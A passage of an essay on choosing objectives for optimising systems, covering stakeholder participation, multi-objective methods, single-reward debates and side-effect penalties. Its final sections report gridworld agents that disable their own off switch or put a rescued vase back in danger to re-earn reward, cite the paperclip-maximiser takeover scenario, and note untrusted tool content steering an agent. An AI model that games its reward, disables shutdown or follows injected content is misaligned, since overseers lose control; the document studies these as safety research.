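Thomas and Uminsky support their account of the problem with many cases of metrics going wrong. They have much less evidence that their three remedies work, because they don't compare organisations that adopted all three with similar ones that didn't. They also don't specify how much say stakeholders should have.

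### Pairwise choices about donated food

After interviewing people, a programmer still has to translate their opinions into an objective. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried to remove that step by letting people build the objective themselves. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. Choosing the nearest organisation saves the volunteer time but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many donors are. Twenty per cent of the organisations were receiving 70 per cent of the donations.

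The 23 participants were three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Lee and colleagues had already interviewed stakeholders about fair allocation. They chose eight factors from those interviews, including travel time, poverty and the date of an organisation's last donation. Each factor had to come up often and have reliable data. They left out how quickly an organisation can hand out food, although it came up in the interviews.

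Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. From these choices, a program estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. A recipient's score is

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈,

where each x is a factor scaled from 0 to 1 and each β is that person's weight for it. Suppose someone's weights are 0.5 for poverty and −0.8 for travel time, and all the others are zero. A distant pantry in a poor area (poverty 0.9, travel time 0.5) scores 0.05, and a nearby one in a richer area (0.2 and 0.1) scores 0.02, so the distant pantry ranks slightly higher.

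Participants also wrote their own scoring rules. They then saw how well those rules and the model learned from their comparisons each predicted their answers to 50 new pairs, and picked the one they thought represented them better. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rules.

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the eligible organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice. Nearly all participants thought votes should depend on people's roles, and on average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. That is about 15 votes for each employee, three for each recipient organisation's representative and fewer than two for each donor.

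Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is equal shares) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

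The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without longer drives. But choosing eligible organisations at random spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so part of the improvement may have come from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' values made a difference, because random choice would not have favoured those areas. Lee and colleagues didn't test an algorithm designed by the staff alone, so they can't show how much the other participants added. The results also come from a simulation, in which no volunteer could turn down a trip.

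The exercise corrected some of the staff's beliefs. They had assumed volunteers cared most about short journeys, but some gave recipients' needs equal weight. One employee realised that she mostly heard from people with complaints.

It also showed that people's stated values can depend on how researchers ask about them. Another employee wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but when she chose between pairs of options, she gave more weight to travel time because the comparisons made her think about daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice.

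The objective in this study came from everyone in the chain except the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, for privacy reasons, and that they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues planned to include the people themselves in later work.

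### Public input on chatbots' rules

AI companies have used surveys and online votes to help write the rules their chatbots follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on such rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people can add statements and agree or disagree with those of others.

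Polis also sorts people into groups that vote alike. The organisers kept statements with broad support across the groups, removed duplicates and turned the rest into a list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic trained one model on this constitution and another on the company's own constitution, using a method in which a model criticises and revises its answers to fit the principles. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two did about equally well on tests of language and maths.

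Requiring broad support keeps out rules that one group could impose on another, but it also keeps out rules that matter enormously to a small group if other people dislike them. The project included only people living in the United States, and the organisers screened for some familiarity with AI. It therefore missed many people who never use a chatbot but have to deal with somebody who does.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people around the world. The company compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It then decided which suggestions to accept and made some changes.

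*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) takes this further by having many people contribute parts of a system. The paper suggests that the contributed models could vote on decisions, as in WeBuildAI. But the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they say they have not put collective governance into practice.

### Written records and impact assessments

A written record can help later staff, auditors and critics notice what an objective leaves out. Thomas and Uminsky recommend model cards and datasheets, which describe the intended uses, assumptions and limitations of a model or dataset. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar document for objectives. In it, designers record what the system optimises and why, which other measures they monitor, who has a stake in the system and how it might fail.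 They update the report as the system changes.

A Reward Report for the parcel firm would list cost per parcel as the objective and might list households woken as something to monitor. If the firm later deleted the second item, the earlier version would show that the firm had known about the noise. However, the report can't include a group its writers never considered, and the firm could record an omission without correcting it.

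EU law will require some organisations to assess such effects in advance. Article 27 of the AI Act covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, they will have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. They must describe

- how, how often and for how long they will use the system
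- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

They must then notify the regulator of the results. The EU has postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, under amendments covered in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

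Article 27 requires an organisation to name the affected groups but not to consult them. The Act's preamble says only that the organisation could involve their representatives. A private employer with an AI hiring tool doesn't have to produce an assessment under this article, and a company whose app sends traffic down a village lane probably doesn't either. Where the duty does apply, the organisation that wants to use the system carries out the assessment, so it has some reason to find the risks acceptable.

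### People whose work goes into AI

Most of these methods look for people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. Ajmani and colleagues studied what they call secondary stakeholders, people who influence AI systems without any direct agreement about them. For example, a volunteer who moderates an online forum may be improving text that a company will use to train a chatbot.

One study interviewed 12 people, three each from among researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Drawing on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, it describes three conditions for meaningful participation. People need to be informed, able to consent or refuse, and able to shape what happens, with each condition depending on the one before.

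Ajmani and colleagues group the experiences they heard about into three types. Reluctant data contributors would withdraw their data if they could. One moderator knew that companies were using her work to train language models, but she could stop this only by leaving her community. Activists fight for better conditions, often without support. One of them had accepted a paid content moderation job described as slightly challenging, then had to watch videos of the war in her home country. Well-intentioned practitioners try to inform people and get their consent, but find this impossible with datasets drawn from huge numbers of people.

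One participant had a much better experience labelling mental-health data for a company that let her refuse sessions she found too distressing. This suggests that some of these problems are avoidable.

The study can't show how common any of these experiences are, because it had 12 participants, recruited partly through advocacy lists and researchers' chat groups. Recruitment also started with people who already had some connection with AI, so someone who has never heard that their writing is in a training set was unlikely to take part.

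### Participation without power

People can take part in every workshop and still have no influence on the decision. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They also argue that participation is work, which organisations can exploit like any other work.

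The word "participation" covers very different activities. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) mentions both projects that gather data from under-represented groups and Turkopticon, a tool that lets low-paid online workers assess the people who hire them. Companies can welcome the first kind without giving up any control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) finds that participatory AI lacks shared principles, which makes it easy for an organisation to choose the least demanding version.

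It is useful to check whether participants could have changed the outcome against the organiser's wishes. WeBuildAI partly passes this check. Participants' models ranked the organisations directly, but a dispatcher could still ignore the ranking. Boston's parents had little say over the timetable's goals, yet they stopped the plan by protesting. That kind of power usually comes late. *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026) argues that top-down governance leaves marginalised communities with little power to deal with harms until after they occur.

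Empty consultation also makes later attempts harder. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may develop "participation fatigue" if organisations keep asking for their views and nothing changes.

Defenders of participation reply that affected people know things designers don't. Meg Young, a researcher on technology governance, argues that their input can direct development towards problems found in practice. The food charity's mistaken belief about its volunteers supports this. Consultation that gives people no power can still be useful as evidence, because an organisation that has heard about a harm can no longer claim it didn't know. But a firm can learn exactly what its neighbours want and then do the opposite, so these replies only partly answer the objection.

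An organisation may also be willing to act but unable to. In Hendrix's interview *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), the data scientist Ben Green recalls helping to build a model that predicted which properties in Memphis needed investment. The city didn't have the money to follow the model's recommendations.

### Who receives an invitation

The results also depend on who takes part. Lee and colleagues recruited volunteers, donors and recipient organisations by emailing the charity's contacts. All but one participant was white, and everyone who reported their education had attended college. Volunteering for the charity also required a car and free time.

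Organisers sometimes invite professionals to speak for the people affected. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studied how a local authority could oversee an automated system used in public services. Its researchers invited municipal staff as direct stakeholders, and ombudsmen and civil society groups as indirect ones. Ombudsmen learn a lot about what goes wrong from the complaints they handle, but they may hear little from people who have never complained.

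Random selection makes a sample fairer but can easily miss a small group. If a system seriously harms one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of those harmed. Organisers can recruit more heavily from groups they expect to suffer harm, pay people for their time and keep the process open to latecomers. These steps help with groups already identified, but for groups nobody has identified, a working complaints system and continued monitoring are probably more useful than a larger workshop.

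### Does agreement make a measure legitimate?

Many philosophers of measurement think an organisation can make a measure politically legitimate by inviting the right people and following their wishes. Ohnesorge (2025) argues in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* that this often can't make it legitimate, because a measure that reflects stakeholders' values may not be a good quantitative measure.

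He is interested in value-laden choices, meaning choices that the evidence does not settle and that have morally significant consequences. For example, a country's carbon emissions could be those from producing the goods it makes or the goods it consumes. Both definitions are purely descriptive, but the choice between them affects which countries get blamed. He also considers something quantified only if scientists can justify adding and subtracting its values, as they can with temperatures.

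His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists should align the value-laden choices in a measure's design with stakeholders' values.
2. To quantify something, scientists have to change the definition and scope of the concept they started with.
3. Frequently, the new quantity cannot serve the stakeholder values that the old concept served.
4. Therefore, scientists frequently should not quantify.

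Ohnesorge presents a dilemma and doesn't ask anyone to accept the conclusion. Anyone who accepts premises 2 and 3 but still wants quantitative measures has to give up premise 1.

His evidence comes from the study of earthquakes. Early intensity scales, such as the ten-level Rossi–Forel scale, ranked an earthquake by its effects at a particular place, including damage and "general panic". Residents sent in reports, and scientists used them to map dangerous areas. But nobody could justify adding or subtracting the levels, because there was no reason to think the step from III to V was as large as the step from V to VII.

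In 1935, Charles Richter introduced a magnitude scale based on the logarithm of the largest movement on a seismograph, adjusted for distance. A tenfold increase in that movement adds one to the magnitude. Its successor, the moment scale, multiplies the area of the fault that slipped by the distance it moved and the rigidity of the rock. These scales give each earthquake one number that scientists can compare across the world, but that number is of little use for deciding which streets need stronger buildings. Seismologists left residents out of the scales' design, and in this century they have had to revive intensity scales to make progress in reducing earthquake risk.

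The argument is valid only if alignment is an absolute requirement. If it is one important aim among several, scientists could sometimes accept a poorly aligned measure because they learn a great deal from it. Premise 3 also includes the word "frequently", but a single case supports only "sometimes". In Ohnesorge's favour, his opponents have no clear counterexample. Their pilot projects measure well-being and mental health, and he points out that nobody has shown these to be quantities in his strict sense.

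The earthquake case also suggests a way to resolve the dilemma. Scientists can use magnitude to study the Earth and intensity to protect people, so residents' values can shape which measures scientists choose and how they use them, even if those values can't shape each measure itself. This fits Thomas and Uminsky's advice to use more than one measure.

For many objective functions, premise 2 is not a problem. The parcel firm can count the households it wakes without redefining anything, and whether to include that count is a question about values. The argument is stronger against an objective that adds a score for "community well-being" to advertising revenue, because the sum makes sense only if each extra point represents the same increase in well-being.

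Ohnesorge gives a good reason to doubt that stakeholders can design any measure they like and still have it work as a quantity. He doesn't show that a measure that reflects their values lacks legitimacy. He wants a standard that leaves scientists free to make unaligned choices while still serving stakeholders' interests in the medium or long term, but he doesn't set one out. A simpler objection may matter more in practice, which is that agreement among the people consulted doesn't justify harming someone nobody consulted.

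### Those who cannot be asked

Some of those affected can't answer questions. The food charity's recipients included an animal shelter and an after-school programme, and an employee of each took part in Lee and colleagues' study. These employees would have known roughly what the animals or children needed, but they also had their own interests, such as deliveries at convenient times.

Researchers can learn something about an animal's preferences by measuring how hard it will work for each option, for example how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest. This has the same weakness as measuring clicks, because the hen can't take account of an illness that will develop months later. Anyone speaking for animals therefore also needs evidence about their health, injuries and signs of pain.

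How well children can speak for themselves depends on their age. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form views the right to express them, and those views get more weight as the child matures. A nine-year-old can describe a frightening road crossing, but an adult has to judge what is best for a baby. Parents usually do this, but their interests don't always match their children's. In Boston, a school start time that suited a child's sleep might have clashed with a parent's work shift.

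Nobody can interview or observe future people, and today's decisions will affect who they are and what they want. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its long-term plans as if they were living in 2060. They tended to favour more ambitious, slower measures than residents who spoke for the present. However, they were still present-day people guessing about the future, and they won't bear the consequences if they guessed wrong.

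The people and animals represented can't correct their spokesperson's mistakes or choose someone else, so the spokesperson should tell everyone else what the evidence is, what is guesswork, and whether they have a personal interest in the outcome. A spokesperson is less likely to be wrong about basic needs than about tastes, since people in 2100 will need clean water whatever they think of today's parks. Protecting a few basic needs with constraints may therefore be better than estimating how future people would trade one thing against another.

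## Writing several values into the objective

A consultation may produce a long list of values, but an optimiser has to select one option. The parcel firm could use any of several standard methods to include cost, sleep and CO2 in its objective. The plan it gets depends on the method and on numbers that somebody has to choose.

### Filtering and weighing

A Pareto filter keeps only the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those for which no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the delivery table, it removes only plan D, which plan C beats on all three measures. Plan A is the cheapest, plan C is the quietest and cleanest, and plan B is cheaper than C and quieter than A, so all three stay.

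Keeping only the Pareto-optimal options doesn't require anyone to say how much sleep is worth, so few people would object to it. But it leaves the hardest part of the decision, which is choosing among those options. In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) point out that this choice is the question of fairness that people wanted to settle.

Scalarisation turns several measures into one number, most simply with a weighted sum. For the parcel firm, the score to minimise could be

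cost per parcel + a × (households woken) + b × (kg of CO2 per 100 parcels).

| Plan | Score with a = 0.001, b = 0.005 | Score with a = 0.001, b = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.55 | 3.30 |
| B | 2.28 | 2.98 |
| C | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| D | 2.64 | 3.29 |

Plan B wins with the lower carbon weight and plan C with the higher one. At 10,000 parcels a night, the first pair of weights prices a household's broken night at 10 euros and CO2 at 500 euros a tonne. The second pair raises the carbon price to 3,000 euros a tonne. The choice switches from B to C when the carbon weight, b, reaches 0.0175, or 1,750 euros a tonne.

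### A shared burden that no weights select

Optimising a weighted sum can never select some reasonable options, whatever the weights. Suppose a haulier can send its lorries past the east village, past the west village or split them between the two. On a scale where 0 means no disturbance, the burdens on the two villages would be (10, 0), (0, 10) or (6, 6). The split is Pareto-optimal, since each of the other options is worse for one village.

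If the east village has weight w and the west village has weight 1 − w, the east route scores 10w, the west route scores 10(1 − w) and the shared route scores 4. The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the shared route loses whatever the weights are. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes such options as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.

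A nonlinear score can select the shared route. The weighted Chebyshev method finds the best value available on each measure, multiplies an option's shortfall on each by a weight, and uses the largest result as the option's score. The lowest score wins. With equal weights, the three routes score 10, 10 and 6, so the method selects the shared route. This resembles maximin, but with villages instead of groups of users. On the delivery table, the method selects B and C with the same two sets of weights as before.

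If the haulier could alternate between the two villages, each would have an average burden of 5, which is better than 6, but a permanent road makes this impossible. Tossing a coin to decide where to build it would also give each village an expected burden of 5, but one of them would still end up with 10. Anyone using a nonlinear score therefore has to decide whether to apply it to the average burden or to the burden each village actually bears.

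### Limits and priority orders

If the firm sets a limit on the number of households woken, it does not need to put a price on waking them. If it minimises cost while waking at most 60 households, it chooses plan B, and with a limit of 30 it chooses plan C. No plan meets a limit of 15, so the firm must find a new plan or relax the limit.

A lexicographic order ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, using the second measure only to break ties on the first. Putting cost first gives plan A, and putting sleep first gives plan C. Exact ties are rare, so lower priorities usually have no effect. Plan C wakes 20 households, so with sleep first, the firm would choose it even over a plan that woke 21 and cost one euro a parcel.

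In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) accept that such orders suit only objectives that people refuse to trade against one another, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice. One existing variant allows some slack at each level. If the firm put sleep first but treated any plan within 20 households of the best as good enough, plans B and C would both qualify, and the firm would choose B because it costs less.

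### Bare minimums and trade-offs

Laufer and colleagues argue that a value written as a constraint is often met only at the minimum level required. If a city requires a new housing development to include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats, a developer that maximises profit will tend to build exactly that number. The constraint gives no reason to prefer one option that meets it over another.

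A value written into the objective has influence at every level, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Shakerinava and colleagues describe an agent that must reach a target on the far side of a dangerous area. If the objective adds a penalty for risk to the length of the path, the best path still cuts through the area because it is shorter. If risk is instead constrained to zero, the agent goes around the area.

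Two changes to the delivery options illustrate both problems. Suppose a new plan, E, costs 2.09 euros, wakes 60 households and emits as much CO2 as plan B. With a limit of 60 households, the firm switches from B to E and wakes 20 more households to save one cent a parcel. With the weighted sum and the lower carbon weight, it keeps plan B, which scores 2.28 against 2.29 for E. Suppose instead that the cost of plan A falls to 1.70 euros. Plan A then has the best weighted sum, 2.25, so the firm switches to it and wakes 400 households, whereas the limit would still rule it out. Using the limit and the weights together gives plan B in both cases, but the firm then has to justify both a limit and a weight for sleep.

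The objective and the constraint can also switch places. In Laufer and colleagues' transport example, a city can hire private companies that maximise profit while guaranteeing some access for low-income neighbourhoods, or it can run a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but they can lead to very different services. Making a value the objective isn't always better because, as Laufer and colleagues observe, a car maker whose only objective was safety would keep its cars parked.

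### The dispute over a single reward

In reinforcement learning, designers usually give an agent a reward after each step, in the form of a single number. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended this practice in "Reward is enough" (2021). They proposed that every ability that makes up an agent's intelligence can be seen as a means of maximising its reward. They accepted that an agent may have several objectives, but said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them. In their view, a solution to the general problem of maximising a single reward would also solve special cases such as multi-objective learning.

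Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They also argue that weighted sums miss some good trade-offs and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn good behaviour for many different weightings and switch quickly when priorities change, which an agent that has received only the total has no basis for doing.

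Vamplew and colleagues' concern about safety is closer to the problem of omitted attributes. Silver and co-authors imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a corporation. They offer this as a hopeful example of how a simple reward could produce general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues compare the agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

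The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about whether a single reward could produce intelligence and the other about whether anyone should build a system that way. Vamplew and colleagues concede that evolution, which selects for reproductive success alone, produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst. An agent with one reward might therefore develop several objectives of its own, but they think it is more practical for designers to specify those objectives directly.

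The case of the two villages is also weaker evidence against single rewards than it looks, because it shows only that weighted sums fail, and a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. For example, a designer could reward the haulier's software with the negative of the larger of the two villages' burdens, which is one number and selects the shared route.

### What one reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when one reward is enough. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. They prove that a single reward, calculated from the latest step alone, can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

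- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same chance of Z does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

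The difficulty comes from the form some goals take, not from how many values a person has, which the list doesn't mention. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about animals, since a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number.

Limits on averages can break independence. Suppose the parcel firm wants the lowest average cost while waking no more than 60 households a night on average. Plan B meets this limit and plan A does not, so the firm prefers B. Now suppose it has to use plan C on nine nights out of ten and can choose only the plan for the tenth. Choosing A now meets the limit, with an average of 58 households, and the average cost is 2.36 euros a parcel, compared with 2.37 euros for B. The firm therefore prefers A. Mixing each plan with the same amount of C has reversed its preference, and maximising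 the average of a single reward cannot reproduce that reversal.

If the firm can mix plans freely, its cheapest policy is to use plan A on one night in 18 and plan B on the rest. This wakes exactly 60 households a night on average, but 400 on each night that uses plan A. A limit on every night would prevent this, so people who ask for a limit need to ask whether it applies to each night or only to the average.

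Lexicographic orders violate continuity instead. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that even a tiny chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option. They prove that representing such preferences takes two numbers, one for the probability of safety and another for how good things are if nothing goes wrong. The second number matters only when options have the same probability of safety. If every delivery carried some tiny risk of a fatal crash, a firm that ranked its options this way would stop delivering.

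These proofs matter less when the options are few and known. If the parcel firm considers only cost and sleep, any weight above 0.015 euros per household makes it choose plan C, the same plan it would choose by putting sleep first. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler single reward may be enough for a specific task in a fixed environment. But a weight that works for the current four plans may fail when somebody adds a fifth.

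Single rewards are also convenient. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that they work well with dynamic programming, a standard technique for solving a long problem one step at a time, and so fit into many existing algorithms.

### Reinforcement learning with several rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards for different objectives separate. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which each action in each state produces a list of m rewards, one per objective. The value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is also a list of m numbers. A delivery agent's list might contain its cost, the number of households it woke and its emissions, each with a minus sign.

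The agent still has to weigh the values against each other to choose an action. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the main methods still combine the separate rewards into one number and optimise that. They also typically need access to every reward function, so they leave out any value that nobody has written a reward function for.

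### A travel agent with three objectives

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MOAE*, tested a system that waits until the end to weigh its objectives against each other. A language model agent plans a trip, and the system scores the plan on three objectives. The task score measures how well the plan meets requirements such as budget and dates. The quality score measures whether the agent used its tools properly and based its decisions on evidence. The risk score rises if untrusted content from those tools influences what the agent does.

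The agent makes seven attempts at each request. After the first, it makes two rounds of three, trying to improve one of the objectives in each attempt. The system then applies a Pareto filter, which removes an attempt if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Two constraints rule out any attempt with a worse task or risk score than the first. The system chooses the final answer from the rest in lexicographic order, picking the one with the highest quality and breaking ties by risk and then by task score.

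The table shows average results for one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 180 travel requests. The equal-weights method also had seven attempts, but it guided its search by a sum that weighted each objective by one-third.

| Answer chosen | Task score | Quality score | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0.493 | 0.946 | 0.533 |
| Equal-weights method | 0.546 | 0.964 | 0.391 |
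| Best task score of the seven | 0.668 | 0.954 | 0.499 |
| Lowest risk of the seven | 0.497 | 0.933 | 0.129 |
| The system's final answer | 0.585 | 0.972 | 0.400 |

Choosing the lowest-risk attempt instead of the one with the best task score cut risk by about three-quarters but lost nearly all the improvement in the task score. With another model, Gemma-4-31B-it, the lowest-risk attempts scored 0.650 on the task, compared with 0.748 for an ordinary single attempt.

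The system's final answers were better than ordinary single attempts on all three objectives for all three models. An agent that is initially bad at several things can improve at all of them before it has to trade one off against another.

The comparison with equal weights is less clear, because the system had higher task and quality scores with every model but lower risk with only one. Jiang and colleagues tested a single set of weights and acknowledge that another might do better. Their system also processed more than seven times as much text per request as a single attempt. Its advantage is that a company can change priorities afterwards without repeating the search.

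### Judgements hidden in the code

Laufer and colleagues note that combining several goals means judging their relative importance. A programmer who types 0.005 instead of 0.03 has decided how much weight the parcel firm will give the climate, perhaps without realising it and probably without anyone else reading that line of code.

Changing the units can have the same effect as changing the weights. Programmers often rescale each measure so that the best available option scores 0 and the worst scores 1. If the parcel firm does this and counts cost double, plan B has the lower, and therefore better, total: 1.39 against 1.78 for plan C. If someone then adds a plan that is identical to plan A except for a higher cost of 3.00 euros a parcel, the wider range of costs shrinks the rescaled cost difference between B and C, and plan C wins by 0.80 to 1.14. The decision changes even though nobody would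 choose the new plan and nobody's values have changed. Removing such dominated plans before rescaling would prevent this reversal.

This is a good reason to publish the weights but not to avoid using them, because choosing plan B over plan C puts some limit on what the firm will pay for quiet and clean air, even if nobody writes it down. If the firm reported the switching point of 1,750 euros a tonne, its critics could dispute a specific figure.

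### Values without a common scale

A deeper objection is that some values may have no correct exchange rate. The philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A small improvement can test whether two options are equally good. Suppose a planner who cares about both money and the climate can't say whether plan B or plan C is better. If the plans were equally good, making plan B one cent cheaper would make it the better plan. If the planner still can't say which is better, the plans were not equally good.

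A weighted sum cannot represent this, because any two totals are either equal or different, and adding one cent to one of two equal totals breaks the tie. The planner's preferences may violate what Bowling and colleagues call completeness. They distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. Chang argues that the options in hard cases need not be incomparable and may instead be "on a par", which differs from being better, worse or equal.

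People choose between such values all the time, but their choices don't necessarily reveal a rate of exchange, though some argue that they do. A planner who picks plan C after much indecision hasn't discovered that CO2 is worth at least 1,750 euros a tonne, and may reasonably choose differently next year. Incommensurability also has limits, since few people would hesitate to emit one more gram of CO2 to let 400 households sleep.

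Kloumann and Tygert call different notions of equity "generally incommensurate" and suggest relying more on boundaries, as legal systems do. Constraints and Pareto filters avoid putting values on a common scale, but they can still leave several options. Showing people those options then seems more honest than letting a formula choose among them.

### Columns that nobody added

All these methods use only the measures that somebody has listed, and the delivery table has no column for drivers' hours. If plan C relied on drivers working 14-hour shifts and plan D did not, plan C would no longer beat plan D on everything that matters, but the Pareto filter would still remove plan D before any manager saw it. Even the least controversial method can therefore discard the best option when a value is missing, and better weights would not bring it back.

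## Limiting and revising optimisation when the missing values cannot be listed

Nobody added drivers' hours to the delivery table, so no choice of weights could protect the drivers. To deal with omissions like this, some researchers have looked for protections that don't depend on a complete list of values. Designers can penalise a system for changing the world, have it treat its objective as incomplete, stop it before it reaches the highest possible score, or replace the objective when it starts to do harm.

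### Penalties for changing the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general charge from an agent's reward at every step:

task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline).

The penalty measures deviation from a baseline state of the world, and β sets its weight. An agent crossing a room gains very little by walking through a vase, so the penalty should stop it from doing so. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too.

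Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is

(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0).

S is the set of all possible states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 (it can't) to 1. The formula gives the average loss of access across all states.

They tested it in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds that an agent crosses one square at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. Suppose that the corner push puts 40 of 100 states out of reach and the sideways push only 5 (invented figures). With β at 30, the penalties are 12 points and 1.5 points, so an agent that loses a point per move will accept a couple of extra moves. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives both pushes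 the maximum penalty, because even the sideways push leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box. Agents that used this measure took the short route.

### What to compare with

If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In another gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry diner. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so agents with a relative reachability penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt.

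Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted solves that problem, since the diner would have eaten anyway. But it caused a different problem in a gridworld where agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation, and some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

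Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the world with a baseline, the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change counts once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. To catch delayed damage, the method also simulates what would happen next if the agent did nothing more. Relative reachability with this baseline did well in all three gridworlds.

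A penalty for side effects, measured against what would happen if the agent did nothing, can still miss some harms. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee inside spills. An agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling the coffee.

### Keeping other goals within reach

The idea of skipping only the latest action came from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

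R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the task reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could still collect for extra goal i, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose there are two extra goals and doing nothing leaves 10 points available for each. An action that leaves 10 points for one goal and 4 for the other has a penalty of 6λ/20, or 0.3λ.

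The extra goals don't have to include anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough. Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things. For example, broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce any kind of widget.

The table shows their results in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

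| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Attainable utility preservation | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
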